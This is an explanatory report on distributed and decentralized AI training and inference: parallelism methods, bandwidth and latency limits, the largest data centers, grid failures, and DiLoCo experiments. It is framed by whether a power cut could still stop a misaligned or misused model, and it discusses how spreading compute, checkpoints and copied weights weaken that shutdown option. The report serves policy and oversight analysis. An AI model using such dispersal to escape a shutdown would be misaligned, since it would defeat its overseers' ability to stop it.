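# Distributed and Decentralized AI Training and Inference, and What a Power Cut Could Still Stop

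## Why AI computing is concentrated and what spreading it out would change

Distributed AI training uses computers in several places to produce one AI model, and distributed inference uses them to run a model that already exists. Usually, a company instead puts tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips into one data center, a group of buildings that can draw as much electricity as a city. This concentration gives whoever controls the electricity a possible way to stop an AI system. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) note in *Distributed and Decentralised Training* that some researchers want governments to keep such an option in case a model turns out to be misaligned or someone misuses it, and they warn that spreading out the computing could weaken it.

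### Training, inference and the units that measure them

A large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude, consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure for combining them with a user's text. Training sets the weights. Chips process a batch of text, compare the model's guess at each next word with the actual next word, and calculate which direction each weight should move to reduce the error. That set of directions is called the gradient. The chips then adjust every weight slightly and move on to the next batch. During inference, which comes after training, the weights stay fixed and chips use them to compute an answer to the user's text.

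Computing work is usually measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation such as an addition or a multiplication. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) estimates that training a recent frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) takes around 10^26 FLOP and a single chatbot response around 10^14, so one training run takes about as much arithmetic as a trillion responses. Because data centers hold many types of chip, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the growth of AI, converts them all into H100-equivalents. One unit is the peak performance of one Nvidia H100, roughly 10^15 operations a second. A single H100 running at that speed would need more than 3,000 years for a frontier training run, while 100,000 of them running at a third of it would need about five weeks.

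### Dividing one model among many chips

So many chips help only if they share the work, which engineers divide in three main ways. Suppose a toy model has four layers (successive stages of calculation), the batch contains eight passages of text, and there are two machines.

Under data parallelism, each machine holds a replica, a full copy of the model, and handles four of the passages. Suppose one weight is 0.50. One machine calculates from its passages that the weight should fall by 0.04, and the other calculates 0.02. The machines exchange these figures, average them to 0.03, and both set the weight to 0.47. This exchange, called synchronization, leaves the replicas identical.

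Pipeline parallelism splits the model between layers. One machine holds layers one and two, the other holds layers three and four, and each block of layers is called a pipeline stage. The first machine passes its intermediate results to the second, then starts on the next passage while the second finishes the previous one. Corrections to the weights travel back along the same route.

Tensor parallelism splits each layer between the machines. Most of the work in a layer is multiplying large tables of numbers, and here each machine does half of every multiplication. The two must combine their halves before either can begin the next layer, so even in this toy model they exchange data at every layer for every batch.

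Large training runs use all three at once, and the choice matters a lot when the power fails. If one of the two machines using data parallelism loses power, the other still has the complete model and can continue at half the speed. If the layers are split between them, losing one machine removes half the model from working memory, and the surviving machine can produce nothing until another machine loads the missing part from a saved copy.

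### Why the chips sit together

In ordinary large-scale training, the chips must update one another several times a second, according to *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare*, a 2025 article from the AI news outlet Transformer. Whether they can depends on the connection's bandwidth, which is how much data it carries per second, and its latency, which is how long a signal takes to arrive. A company can add bandwidth by laying more fiber, but that doesn't reduce latency, because light takes about 5 microseconds to travel a kilometer through glass, and no equipment can speed it up. Over 1,000 kilometers, that comes to about 5 milliseconds each way, plus a small delay at every switch.

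Either bandwidth or latency can be the obstacle. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* considers a business internet connection with a bandwidth of 10 gigabits per second and a latency of 100 milliseconds. In one second it can deliver the gradient of a model with about 560 million weights. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth has 2 trillion weights, so sending its gradient over the same line would take most of an hour, and the 100 milliseconds of latency would hardly matter. With tensor parallelism, latency is the obstacle. A model with 100 layers, split between machines 1,000 kilometers apart that exchange results once per layer, would spend half a second waiting on each pass even if the line had unlimited bandwidth.

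Operators pack AI chips close together so that they can exchange data quickly. *Beyond A Single AI Cluster*, a survey of the field by Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), estimates that long-distance networks between regions run 10 to 100 times slower than the connections between neighboring chips. Nvidia's NVL72, a standard product, holds 72 chips in a rack a little over two meters tall. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* puts its power consumption at more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times that of a rack in an ordinary data center. Operators then put thousands of racks side by side.

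AI data centers don't need to be near their users. A signal from Texas reaches New York in about 12.5 milliseconds, while a model may take ten seconds to write a long answer. Their location depends mostly on electricity, which is also the main reason for companies to spread out. Epoch AI found that a US request to connect 200 megawatts or more to the grid takes over 55 months to process, and the head of the utility NextEra has said that some locations could readily support one gigawatt but that five "would take some work". But linked sites need more permits and more complicated engineering, and they have more connections that can break. In late 2025, Epoch AI judged that companies would build single campuses as large as they could and link distant ones only when they had to. Newer training methods that synchronize far less often weaken the technical case for a single campus, but a single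 campus is still more convenient.

### The largest sites

Epoch AI estimates the size of AI data centers from satellite images, permits and company statements. These were the three largest by electrical capacity in late November 2026:

| Site | Capacity for computing equipment | Computing power |
|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Memphis, Tennessee (SpaceXAI) | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 H100-equivalents |
| New Carlisle, Indiana (Amazon, for Anthropic) | 1,037 MW | 818,000 H100-equivalents |
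| Stargate Abilene, Texas (Oracle, for OpenAI) | 824 MW | 1,019,000 H100-equivalents |

The megawatt figures are what the computing equipment could draw at full load. Epoch AI says actual consumption typically averages 60 to 80 percent of capacity, which for Colossus 2 would be about 750 to 1,000 megawatts before cooling and other overhead. The city of San Diego averages about 800 megawatts. The estimates are rough, and Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts about four in five of them within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. They also go out of date quickly. On November 6 the same chart listed Colossus 2 at 946 megawatts, behind New Carlisle, and projected that a Microsoft site in Wisconsin would reach 2,263 megawatts by 2028. By Epoch AI's count, the record for computing power at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

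Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported in September 2026 that 86 sites held an estimated 44 percent of global AI computing power. Ownership is even more concentrated, with five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owning 71 percent of that power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Operators usually divide the chips at a large site among training, experiments and inference for customers, so a power failure there would interrupt all three.

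### How electricity reaches a site, and what a cut removes

Power plants feed high-voltage lines, which run to substations that lower the voltage and send the current on to customers. The whole network is a regional grid. The 48 contiguous US states have three that operate largely independently, one in the east, one in the west and one covering most of Texas, according to EIA's *U.S. electric system is made up of interconnections and balancing authorities* (2016). Within each grid, current can take many routes, and losing one line or plant usually leaves every customer supplied. A failure of the regional grid can black out a much larger area. On April 28, 2025, all of continental Spain and Portugal lost power, while the rest of Europe saw no significant disturbance apart from a brief disruption in a corner of France, according to *28 April 2025 Blackout* by ENTSO-E, the association of European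 grid operators. A failed substation cuts power to a district. When a transformer caught fire at the North Hyde substation in west London in March 2025, 66,919 customers lost power, according to NESO, the operator of Britain's electricity system. A fault in a site's own connection or wiring affects only that site.

Data centers can keep running when they lose grid power. *Incident Review*, published in January 2025 by NERC, which sets reliability standards for North American grids, describes the sequence inside a data center. Batteries take over instantly and are meant to last only through a brief disturbance or until the backup generators, normally diesel, have started. Three data centers lost their grid supply in the North Hyde fire, and all three kept operating on generators. The largest example so far was on July 22, 2026, when a single failed line in northern Virginia led data centers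 drawing about 3,800 megawatts to disconnect themselves and switch to backup power. The grid could still have supplied them, and its operator, PJM, complained that their protective equipment was too sensitive.

Backup power has limits. *When the Lights Went Out* (Hohlfeld) reports, from measurements of internet traffic, that diesel generators at one major data center began to fail hours into the Iberian blackout and parts of the building lost power. US air pollution rules also make it hard to run a gigawatt's worth of diesel generators for more than a few hours, though that limit is legal rather than physical. Some sites have their own gas-fired power plants and may keep running when the regional grid goes down. Anyone trying to shut down such a site would have to stop its fuel supply or switch off the equipment on site. Evidence about accidental blackouts therefore applies only partly to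 deliberate shutdowns, and vice versa.

### Three forms of dispersal

The mildest way to spread out AI computing is to link a few large data centers, usually run by one company, over dedicated fiber. If each has its own substation, one substation failure shuts down at most one of them. Whether one blackout could shut them all down depends on how far apart they are, which companies seldom publish. Kryś and colleagues report that GPT-4.5 and Gemini 1.5 were trained across several data centers, but could not establish how far apart the centers were.

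A second arrangement uses many small clusters, such as a few racks at a university, some rented machines at a cloud provider, and a server room in an office. If one loses power, only a small part of the total capacity is lost. The many locations may still belong to only a few owners, though. The researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz told Transformer that only around a dozen companies own enough hardware for a frontier model, even counting all their locations together, so a government would still have few firms to deal with.

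Consumer devices such as gaming computers, laptops and phones are the most scattered form of AI computing and the least protected from power cuts. During the Iberian blackout, homes lost electricity for up to ten hours and traffic at the region's main internet exchanges fell by 33 to 70 percent, while most data centers kept running. A network of a hundred thousand home computers in Spain would have failed together that afternoon. Avoiding this requires devices in several grid regions. Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, told Transformer in 2025 that training a frontier model on a network of ordinary computers was almost impossible because the internet is too slow and unreliable. Running a finished model on one such computer is much less demanding.

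Distributed computing takes place in several locations, whoever is in charge, while decentralized computing has several owners and no single party controls all the hardware. Writers often use the two terms interchangeably. A company that trains across five of its own campuses is doing distributed training, which its management can end with one order, but Epoch AI calls this "decentralized" too. Kryś and colleagues use a stricter definition, reserving the word for community projects without a central coordinator. By their account, no training system had fully met that standard by mid-2025. Some projects with volunteers on several continents still relied on one organization to assign the work. These distinctions matter for stopping a system because location determines what a power cut can reach, and ownership and coordination determine how many people somebody would have to persuade or compel.

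### Interrupted runs and stored models

Working memory loses its contents when the power fails, but disks keep theirs, so engineers regularly save a checkpoint to disk. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights and the other figures needed to resume training from that point. If a run saves one every hour and the power fails 40 minutes after the last, 40 minutes of work are lost. Training then resumes when the power returns, or at another site that has a copy of the checkpoint and enough chips.

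Stopping a training run therefore does not delete a model. The latest checkpoint is itself a model, less trained than its makers intended but often usable, and earlier finished models are unaffected. A model with 70 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes and fits on a portable drive. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, so copies may be on thousands of disks, with no list of who owns them.

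Whether a training run survives a power cut and whether an already trained model keeps running are separate questions. A training run can continue only if enough chips still have power, together hold every part of the model, and can keep exchanging results. A trained model can serve a handful of users from one intact copy of the weights on one powered machine with enough memory. But ChatGPT had roughly a billion weekly users in June 2026, by Ostrovsky's figures, far more than a few machines could serve. Kryś and colleagues similarly note that having the file of an open-weight model takes few resources, but running it at scale still takes specialized hardware, which is mostly in large data centers. A power cut could therefore make a model unavailable to nearly everyone who uses it, even if copies of the weights survive.

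## Calculations of how much data separated sites must exchange

Whether distant sites can train one model together depends largely on how long the chips take to process a batch and how long the sites then need to exchange the results. If a batch takes a minute and the exchange takes a second, distance slows training very little, but if the exchange takes a week, the chips sit idle almost all the time. Researchers can estimate the exchange time from the size of the model and the speed of the connection, without training anything.

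### The time for one synchronization

Under data parallelism, each site sends out its gradient, which contains one number for every weight, and receives the average of all the sites' gradients. The traffic per site is therefore at least twice the size of the gradient, as Scher and Thiergart explain in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024). Dividing by the bandwidth gives the time:

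synchronization time = 2 × number of weights × bits per weight ÷ bandwidth

Each number in a gradient usually takes 32 or 16 bits. The factor of two applies when sending and receiving share the line's capacity. If the line can do both at full speed at once, the exchange takes about half as long.

An example in Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) uses a typical home connection, which uploads 60 megabits per second, and allows ten minutes for each exchange. The line can carry 36 billion bits in that time, half of them outgoing. Those 18 billion outgoing bits are enough for a model of about 560 million weights at 32 bits each, which Epoch AI rounds to 600 million.

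The second example is DeepSeek v3, a Chinese open-weight model with 671 billion weights. Its developers trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At 63 million tokens per batch, that makes about 235,000 batches, with one synchronization per batch. Each synchronization would move 2 × 671 billion × 32 bits, or 43 trillion bits, and take just over eight days on the home connection. All 235,000 would take more than 5,000 years, not counting calculation time.

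Data centers have much faster connections. The table repeats the DeepSeek v3 calculation for several data centers, using link speeds from Epoch AI and leaving out latency.

| Connection | Bandwidth | One synchronization | All 235,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home upload | 60 megabits/s | 8.3 days | 5,300 years |
| Business internet line | 10 gigabits/s | 72 minutes | 32 years |
| One data center network port | 400 gigabits/s | 107 seconds | 292 days |
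| All external ports of one NVL72 rack | 28.8 terabits/s | 1.5 seconds | 4 days |
| Dedicated fiber between large sites (hypothetical) | 6,000 terabits/s | 7 milliseconds | 28 minutes |

If the run is to take 100 days, the chips have about 37 seconds per batch, so a single port would be roughly three times too slow. Epoch AI aims for an exchange that adds no more than 5 percent to the calculation time, which here means 1.8 seconds and requires about 23 terabits per second. The transatlantic cable MAREA carries 200 terabits per second. Ordinary data parallelism can therefore work over long distances, but not over the connections that households and most businesses have.

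The fastest link in the table comes from Epoch AI's sketch of a 10-gigawatt training run spread over 23 sites in the eastern United States, each near a gas power plant with spare capacity. A 4,800-kilometer ring of fiber would connect them. The model would have 72 trillion weights, and the sites would synchronize in about 220 milliseconds after every five seconds of calculation. Epoch AI estimates that the network would cost $410 million, less than 1 percent of the cost of building the data centers. The largest site would have about 8 percent of the power, so one failed substation would probably remove less than a tenth of the computing. But all 23 sites are in the eastern grid, and a grid-wide blackout could reach all of them.

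Rearranging the formula gives the bandwidth that a training run needs. Scher and Thiergart did this for Meta's Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion weights and took 6.2 seconds per training batch. At 16 bits per weight, each group of 128 chips would have to send about 810 gigabytes and receive as much in that time, or 131 gigabytes per second each way. They estimate that for inference, a group of the same size that holds the whole model and exchanges only text needs about 85 kilobytes per second, 1.5 million times less. A site with its own copy of the weights therefore needs almost no data from other sites to keep serving users. Scher and Thiergart suggest that an international agreement could cap the bandwidth between groups of chips so that each group could answer users but could not join a large training run.

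### When latency matters

The formula leaves out latency, but this makes little difference when exchanges are rare and large. Even on the 4,800-kilometer ring, where a signal takes 24 milliseconds to travel the full length, latency would add only about an hour and a half in total over 235,000 synchronizations. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) cites a similar finding from the chip research institute IMEC, whose performance model has separate terms for latency, bandwidth and calculation. The latency term was negligible for training but not for inference.

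Latency matters much more when the sites split the layers between them. Data parallelism incurs the delay twice per batch, pipeline parallelism once per stage and tensor parallelism several times per layer, according to *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024). If tensor parallelism requires two exchanges per layer in each of the forward and backward passes, a model with 120 layers has 480 waits per batch. These waits total about 4 milliseconds between neighboring chips, at 9 microseconds each, and 2.4 seconds between sites 1,000 kilometers apart, where data parallelism would wait for only 10 milliseconds. Latency affects text generation even more, because a split model incurs the delays again for every token it produces.

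### Why wider layers need less communication

Pipeline parallelism suffers less from distance than tensor parallelism does, and it becomes easier to run over slow connections as layers get wider. Ryabinin, Dettmers and colleagues (2023), in *SWARM Parallelism*, call this the square-cube law. They treat the work of a pipeline stage as multiplying two n-by-n tables of numbers, which takes about n³ operations but sends only n² numbers to the next stage. When n is 1,000, a machine does a billion multiplications and sends a million numbers, or 1,000 multiplications for each number sent. When n is 2,000, it does eight billion and sends four million, or 2,000 for each. The machine therefore spends twice as long calculating per number sent, which gives a slow connection more time to keep up.

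In a real language model, the number of tokens in a batch does not have to grow with layer width. If it stays fixed, doubling the width roughly quadruples the arithmetic and doubles the data passed between stages, so the ratio of arithmetic to data again doubles.

Ryabinin and colleagues tested the argument on Nvidia V100 chips joined by 500-megabit connections. With the narrow layers of BERT, a small language model from 2018, the chips were busy 18 percent of the time. A round-trip delay of 100 milliseconds, typical between continents, cut that to 3 percent. With layers as wide as those of GPT-3, the chips were busy 82 percent of the time without added delay and 60 percent with it. The V100 dates from 2017, however. An H100 is about eight times as fast, so it would finish each piece of work sooner and spend more of its time waiting for data over the same connection.

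Data parallelism gets no such benefit from wider layers, because the gradient grows as fast as the number of weights. In Llama 3.1, each layer passes on 16,384 numbers per token, so a batch of 16 million tokens sends about 520 gigabytes across a boundary between two pipeline stages, compared with 810 gigabytes for the gradient. The pipeline's advantage would grow with a wider model and shrink with a larger batch.

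### The estimated limit at 2 × 10^28 FLOP

Moving data also limits training inside a single data center. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph simulated three-month runs on H100s with standard connections. They looked for the training size at which utilization (the share of a chip's peak speed that is used) falls to 80 percent of what a single chip can sustain. Ordinary models reached that threshold at about 2 × 10^28 FLOP, and sparse models, which use only some of their weights for each token, at 7 × 10^28. The first figure is about 40 times Epoch AI's estimate for xAI's Grok 4, the largest training run Epoch knew of in 2025.

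The limit arises because larger models also need more training text. A common rule of thumb is 20 tokens per weight, so a model with ten times as many weights needs ten times as many tokens and a hundred times as much arithmetic. If the batch size stays the same, the chips must make ten times as many updates in the same three months, so each update must take a tenth of the time. Adding chips helps at first, but each chip then does less of the work, and eventually moving the data takes longer than the arithmetic. Larger batches would reduce the number of updates needed, but beyond the critical batch size, adding more text to each batch barely improves the gradient.

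Past the efficiency limit, a company could continue at greater expense until it reached a harder barrier, the latency wall. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*, a companion article to the paper, gives a formula for it:

largest number of weights = training time × batch size ÷ (80 × number of layers × latency)

The 80 is 20 training tokens per weight multiplied by four waits per layer. For a three-month run with a batch of 4 million tokens, 120 layers and 9 microseconds per wait, the limit is about 400 trillion weights, or 2 × 10^31 FLOP. Adding chips would not raise it. If each wait is instead 5 milliseconds, the time a signal needs to cross 1,000 kilometers of fiber, the limit falls to about 650 billion weights and 5 × 10^25 FLOP, about a tenth of Epoch AI's estimate of the compute used to train Grok 4. But the FLOP limit rises with the square of the batch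 size, so it would be about 250 times as high for a run with batches as large as DeepSeek v3's.

Epoch AI does not appear to have formally revised the 2 × 10^28 figure, but its publications give reasons to treat it as provisional. The companion article mentions a study, published days before the paper, which found that useful batch sizes grow faster than Erdil and Schneider-Joseph had assumed. Using that result would raise the efficiency limit to about 3 × 10^30 FLOP. With even faster growth, their simulation gives 3 × 10^33, which they call "rather optimistic".

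Epoch AI's 23-site plan also exceeds the original limit. It describes a run of 5 × 10^28 FLOP with batches of 1.1 billion tokens and chips running at 30 percent of peak speed, and it does not mention the earlier estimate. This doesn't refute the limit, because the plan assumes engineers have already solved the coordination problems within each site, which Erdil and Schneider-Joseph were modeling. Their figure is best read as an estimate for 2024 hardware with slowly growing batches.

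### Rarer exchanges over imperfect links

The synchronization formula implies that sites can save time by sending fewer bits per weight or synchronizing less often. Methods derived from DiLoCo do both. Each site makes many updates, called inner steps, to its own replica before an outer step merges the replicas' progress. For DeepSeek v3 on home connections, synchronizing once every 500 inner steps would cut communication time from 5,300 years to about 11. Sending 4 bits per weight instead of 32 would cut it further, to 16 months. Scher and Thiergart think a 10,000-fold reduction in traffic is probably possible. For Llama 3.1, that would mean 13 megabytes per second each way, which a fast home connection can carry.

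According to *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), exchanging updates less often reduces the average traffic but not its peak, because each exchange is as large as before. Sites can also exchange updates with only a few partners at a time. *Unifying Local Communications and Local Updates for LLM Pretraining* (2026) simulates training a 70-billion-weight model on 16 machines with eight chips each, where one machine's connection is a fifth as fast as the others. To keep the chips busy more than 80 percent of the time, the other connections had to reach about 10 gigabits per second when each machine exchanged updates with one partner, and about 20 when it exchanged them with two.

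Operators usually design long-distance fiber to deliver data without errors 99.999 percent of the time, which allows about five minutes of failure a year. In *A Link Budget for Learning*, Reddy (2026) investigated whether training needs that much reliability. Reddy simulated four sites connected to a central hub by 1,000 kilometers of standard fiber, with an amplifier every 80 kilometers. Each site took 50 inner steps on a small test problem and sent the resulting change in its weights to the hub, which averaged the four changes and returned an update. Reddy then degraded the link and measured how much the model's final error rose compared with training over a perfect link.

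The error rose by about 1 percent when the distortion reached one fiftieth of the update's power, a ratio of 17 decibels. Sending five bits per number kept the distortion below that level and raised the error by 0.4 percent, while four bits raised it by 1.8 percent and three by 5.2 percent. Training also tolerated interruptions. When each site missed 2 percent of the rounds, the error rose by 0.8 percent, which was within the margin of uncertainty, and when each missed 10 percent, it rose by 2.4 percent. Long outages covering roughly a quarter of the rounds raised it by 16 percent. In the simulation, a site with a broken link misses the round, as a site without electricity would.

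The few bits that encode scale factors had to arrive intact. Each block of 32 numbers shares one scale factor to save space, and one wrong bit in it can make all 32 numbers far too large. In a test on a language model with 70 million weights, an error rate of one in a million among the scale bits ended the run, while training could tolerate an error rate of one in a hundred among the other bits.

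Most of the gain in speed came from sending fewer bits per number. Going from 16 bits to five tripled the capacity of a single wavelength of light, from 52 billion to 158 billion numbers per second, while accepting more downtime added only 6 percent. At the higher rate, one wavelength could carry an update for a model the size of DeepSeek v3 in about four seconds.

These requirements are tentative. Reddy derived the 17 decibels and the 2 percent from a network with 22,000 weights, about 30 million times smaller than DeepSeek v3, and assumed how the link's quality varies instead of fitting it to measurements from a working cable. One bit per number was enough for the 70-million-weight model, but Reddy trained it only once and stopped far from the end of training. The same one-bit code failed on the small network, which Reddy trained to the end. The study therefore does not show how accurate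 the updates must be late in the training of a language model.

### What the formulas leave out

The synchronization formula has no term for how much a model learns between exchanges. Synchronizing once every 500 steps saves the same amount of traffic even if the model learns only half as much in those steps as it would by synchronizing at every step. In that case, the run needs about twice the computing to reach the same result. Some loss of learning is to be expected because replicas that train separately on different text drift apart, and averaging them can undo part of what each has learned. Researchers have to train models both ways and compare them to find out how large the loss is and whether it grows with the number of sites or the size of the model.

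## Experiments on training with infrequent synchronization

Most work since 2023 on training a model over slow connections builds on DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication. In *DiLoCo* (2023), Douillard, Feng and colleagues at Google DeepMind adapted the method from federated averaging, which trains a model on many phones without collecting their users' data. Researchers compare DiLoCo with ordinary training by measuring the loss, a model's average error in predicting text it has not seen.

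### One round of DiLoCo

1. Every site starts with a copy of the shared model.
2. Each site trains its copy for H inner steps on its own share of the text. It uses AdamW, a standard training method that sets the size of each weight's steps by how large its recent gradients have been. The site keeps AdamW's records to itself.
3. Each site subtracts its new weights from the ones it started with. The difference is its outer gradient.
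4. The sites exchange their outer gradients and average them.
5. They apply the average to the old shared weights with Nesterov momentum, which adds part of the movement from earlier rounds. If several rounds push a weight the same way, it moves faster.
6. Every site receives the new shared weights, and the next round begins.

Write θ for the old shared weights, θᵢ for the weights of replica i after its inner steps, k for the number of replicas and m for the momentum carried over from earlier rounds. The outer step is then:

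Δᵢ = θ − θᵢ

Δ = (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₖ) ÷ k

new m = β × m + Δ

new θ = θ − α × (Δ + β × new m)

Douillard and colleagues set α, the outer learning rate, to 0.7 and β to 0.9.

Suppose two replicas start with a weight of 0.50. After 500 inner steps, one has moved it to 0.40 and the other to 0.46. Their outer gradients are 0.10 and 0.04, which average 0.07. There is no earlier momentum, so m becomes 0.07 and the weight falls by 0.7 × (0.07 + 0.9 × 0.07), or 0.093, to 0.407. Plain averaging would have given 0.43. In the next round, the two outer gradients average only 0.03, but m becomes 0.9 × 0.07 + 0.03, or 0.093, and the weight falls by another 0.080, to 0.327. Because of momentum, this drop is more than twice the replicas' average change in that round.

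DiLoCo keeps five numbers in memory for each weight, compared with three in ordinary training with AdamW, because it also needs the old shared weight and its momentum (Douillard, Donchev and colleagues, 2025, *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication*). At four bytes per number, a model with 100 billion weights needs 2 terabytes of memory for each replica, as much as 25 H100s have. A replica of a large model therefore needs a cluster of machines, and a home computer can hold only a small part of it.

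### The original experiment

In 2023, Douillard and colleagues tested models with 60, 150 and 400 million weights. In their main test, they trained the 150-million-weight model normally for 24,000 steps, then made eight replicas, which each trained for another 64,000 steps and synchronized every 500. To make the task harder, they sorted the text by content so that each replica trained on a different kind. They measured perplexity, another way of expressing loss. A perplexity of 15 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 15 equally likely tokens.

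| Training after the first 24,000 steps | Arithmetic | Time | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| One replica | 1× | 1× | 16.23 |
| Ordinary data parallelism, batch 8 times as large | 8× | 1× | 15.30 |
| DiLoCo with eight replicas | 8× | 1× | 15.02 |
| One replica, 8 times as many steps | 8× | 8× | 14.72 |

DiLoCo produced a better model than ordinary data parallelism with an enlarged batch, using the same amount of computation and synchronizing 500 times less often. But this was a weak baseline. The last row of the table shows that taking more steps with smaller batches produced a better model than DiLoCo with the same computation, though training took eight times as long.

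Perplexity was only 2.9 percent higher with 1,000 inner steps between synchronizations than with 50. Increasing the number of replicas from 8 to 64 used eight times as much text and computation but lowered perplexity only from 15.02 to 14.96.

### How the penalty changes with size and replicas

In *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025) ran a stricter comparison at Google. Every model of a given size received the same total amount of text, about 20 tokens per weight, however many replicas shared it. The replicas synchronized every 30 steps, far more often than in the 2023 experiment. For models from 35 million to 2.4 billion weights, the researchers searched for the best learning rates and batch size for each number of replicas. They used the resulting patterns to choose settings for models with 4 and 10 billion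 weights, which would have taken too much computation to tune.

| Weights | Loss with ordinary training | 2 replicas | 4 replicas | 8 replicas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | 3.485 | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | 2.653 | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | 2.326 | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 4 billion | 2.224 | −0.2% | +0.3% | not tested |
| 10 billion | 2.090 | −0.2% | +0.3% | not tested |

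The penalty grew with the number of replicas and shrank as models got larger. With two replicas, models of 2.4 billion weights or more did slightly better than with ordinary training. DiLoCo with a single replica, which saves no communication, had a lower loss than ordinary training at every size. The occasional momentum step improves training by itself, and this benefit can outweigh a small penalty from splitting the work.

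It is less clear that the penalty keeps shrinking as models grow. With four replicas, the penalty calculated from the losses was 0.26 percent at 2.4 billion weights, 0.27 percent at 4 billion and 0.29 percent at 10 billion. The curves that Charles and colleagues fitted to the smaller models cross at about 4 billion weights, so four replicas should have beaten ordinary training above that size, but at 10 billion they still did slightly worse. Imperfect settings for the two largest models may be the reason. The curves were also off by 3 to 4 percent in predicting the losses at 10 billion weights, an error more than ten times the size of the penalty.

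Charles and colleagues also varied the interval between synchronizations from 1 to 300 steps. Synchronizing at every step worked worst. Among the other settings, longer intervals raised the loss, but less so for larger models. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) reports instead that long intervals did more harm at 600 million and 1.5 billion weights than at 160 million. Whether a very large model could go hundreds of steps between synchronizations is therefore unsettled.

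A company with a few campuses could divide training among them with only a small increase in loss. Splitting the training of a model with 2.4 billion weights eight ways raised its loss by about 1 percent. With the work spread over eight equal sites, a substation failure at one would remove 12.5 percent of the computing power.

### From 8 replicas to 10,000

A 1 percent difference in loss sounds trivial, but it takes a good deal of computing to make up. Charles and colleagues summarized their results in one formula, with N for the number of weights and M for the number of replicas:

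loss = 19.226 × N^(−0.0985) × M^(0.0116)

Because the training text grows in proportion to the model, doubling the weights takes four times the computation. Closing a gap in loss therefore requires multiplying the computation by the ratio of the higher loss to the lower, raised to the power 2 ÷ 0.0985, or about 20. By this conversion, closing a 1 percent gap takes about 22 percent more computation.

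Epoch AI interpreted the study as showing that a run with eight replicas needs 1.5 times as much computing as a run with one to reach the same result. The formula gives 1.6 times. The measured losses give 2.2 times at 35 million weights, 1.5 at 550 million and 1.3 at 2.4 billion. Epoch AI's figure is therefore a fair average of the tests but somewhat pessimistic for the larger models.

Epoch AI then extended the figure to 10,000 replicas and estimated that training would take 6 times the computing, an extrapolation it called naive. The calculation multiplies the computing required by 1.5 for every eightfold increase in replicas, and 10,000 is about 4.4 such increases. The formula itself gives 8.8 times. But the study tested no more than eight replicas, so both estimates are for 1,250 times the largest number tested. Charles and colleagues tried four kinds of formula, and the one that best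 predicted losses they had held back puts the number of replicas in the exponent of N. At 10,000 replicas, that formula makes the absurd prediction that larger models perform worse than small ones, which shows that a formula can fit the range from one to eight very well and be worthless at 10,000.

Later experiments covered part of that range. Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining*, trained a model with 512 million weights, synchronizing every 50 steps. Ordinary training reached a loss of 2.69, while DiLoCo reached 2.81 with 8 replicas, 2.87 with 16 and 2.93 with 32. By the same conversion, 32 replicas needed almost six times the computing, the increase Epoch AI had projected for 10,000. Horoi, Thérien and colleagues (2026), in *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?*, used up to 128 replicas of a model with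 178 million weights. With 128, the loss was 16.5 percent above that of ordinary training, which corresponds to about 22 times the computing. The conversion is rough for gaps this large and comes from models trained on different text, but the penalty clearly rose much faster than the formula predicts.

One reason is that the replicas have to share each batch. Horoi and colleagues used batches of 524,000 tokens, so each of the 128 replicas had only about 4,000 tokens per step, or two passages of text. Gradients from so little text are very noisy. Larger batches help, and Charles and colleagues found that DiLoCo tolerates them better than ordinary training does. But in their fits, the best batch size grows only with about the cube root of the number of replicas. With 10,000 replicas, the best batch would be about 23 times as large as with one, so each replica would get less than 1/400 of the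 tokens that a single replica training alone would get.

The penalty seems to be much smaller for larger models. With 16 replicas and the same 50-step interval, Sarfi and colleagues measured a penalty of 6.7 percent at 512 million weights and 1.3 percent at 2 billion. So the sixfold estimate for 10,000 replicas could be wrong in either direction, and no experiment has been close enough to that scale to settle it.

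Ten thousand machines don't have to hold 10,000 replicas, so that count may not be the relevant one. Machines with good connections can form one replica together, and a model too large for one machine has to be split across several anyway. A company with ten campuses needs only ten replicas. The drawbacks of very high replica counts matter mainly for networks of small owners with slow connections, whose machines could each hold a complete but fairly small model.

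### Synchronizing in pieces during training

DiLoCo still sends the whole update at once, and the chips sit idle during the transfer. Streaming DiLoCo, which Douillard and colleagues introduced in 2025, changes this in three ways.

Streaming DiLoCo divides the model into fragments of three layers and synchronizes each fragment every 100 steps, on staggered schedules. A 24-layer model has eight fragments, so peak traffic is an eighth of what it would be if the whole model were synchronized at once.

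The replicas also keep training while a fragment is in transit. When the merged fragment arrives a few steps later, each replica averages it with its own newer version. The merged version is slightly out of date, but the loss rose by less than 0.2 percent for delays of up to ten steps. The researchers recommend a delay of no more than five steps, since longer delays saved little more time.

Finally, the replicas send each number in four bits instead of the usual 16 or 32. This is called quantization. One bit gives the sign and three give the size, to the nearest power of two. The receiving site converts the numbers back to 32 bits before adding them up, so that rounding errors don't accumulate in the sum.

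Douillard and colleagues compared the full method with ordinary training on a model with a billion weights and up to 250 billion tokens:

| | Ordinary training | Streaming DiLoCo |
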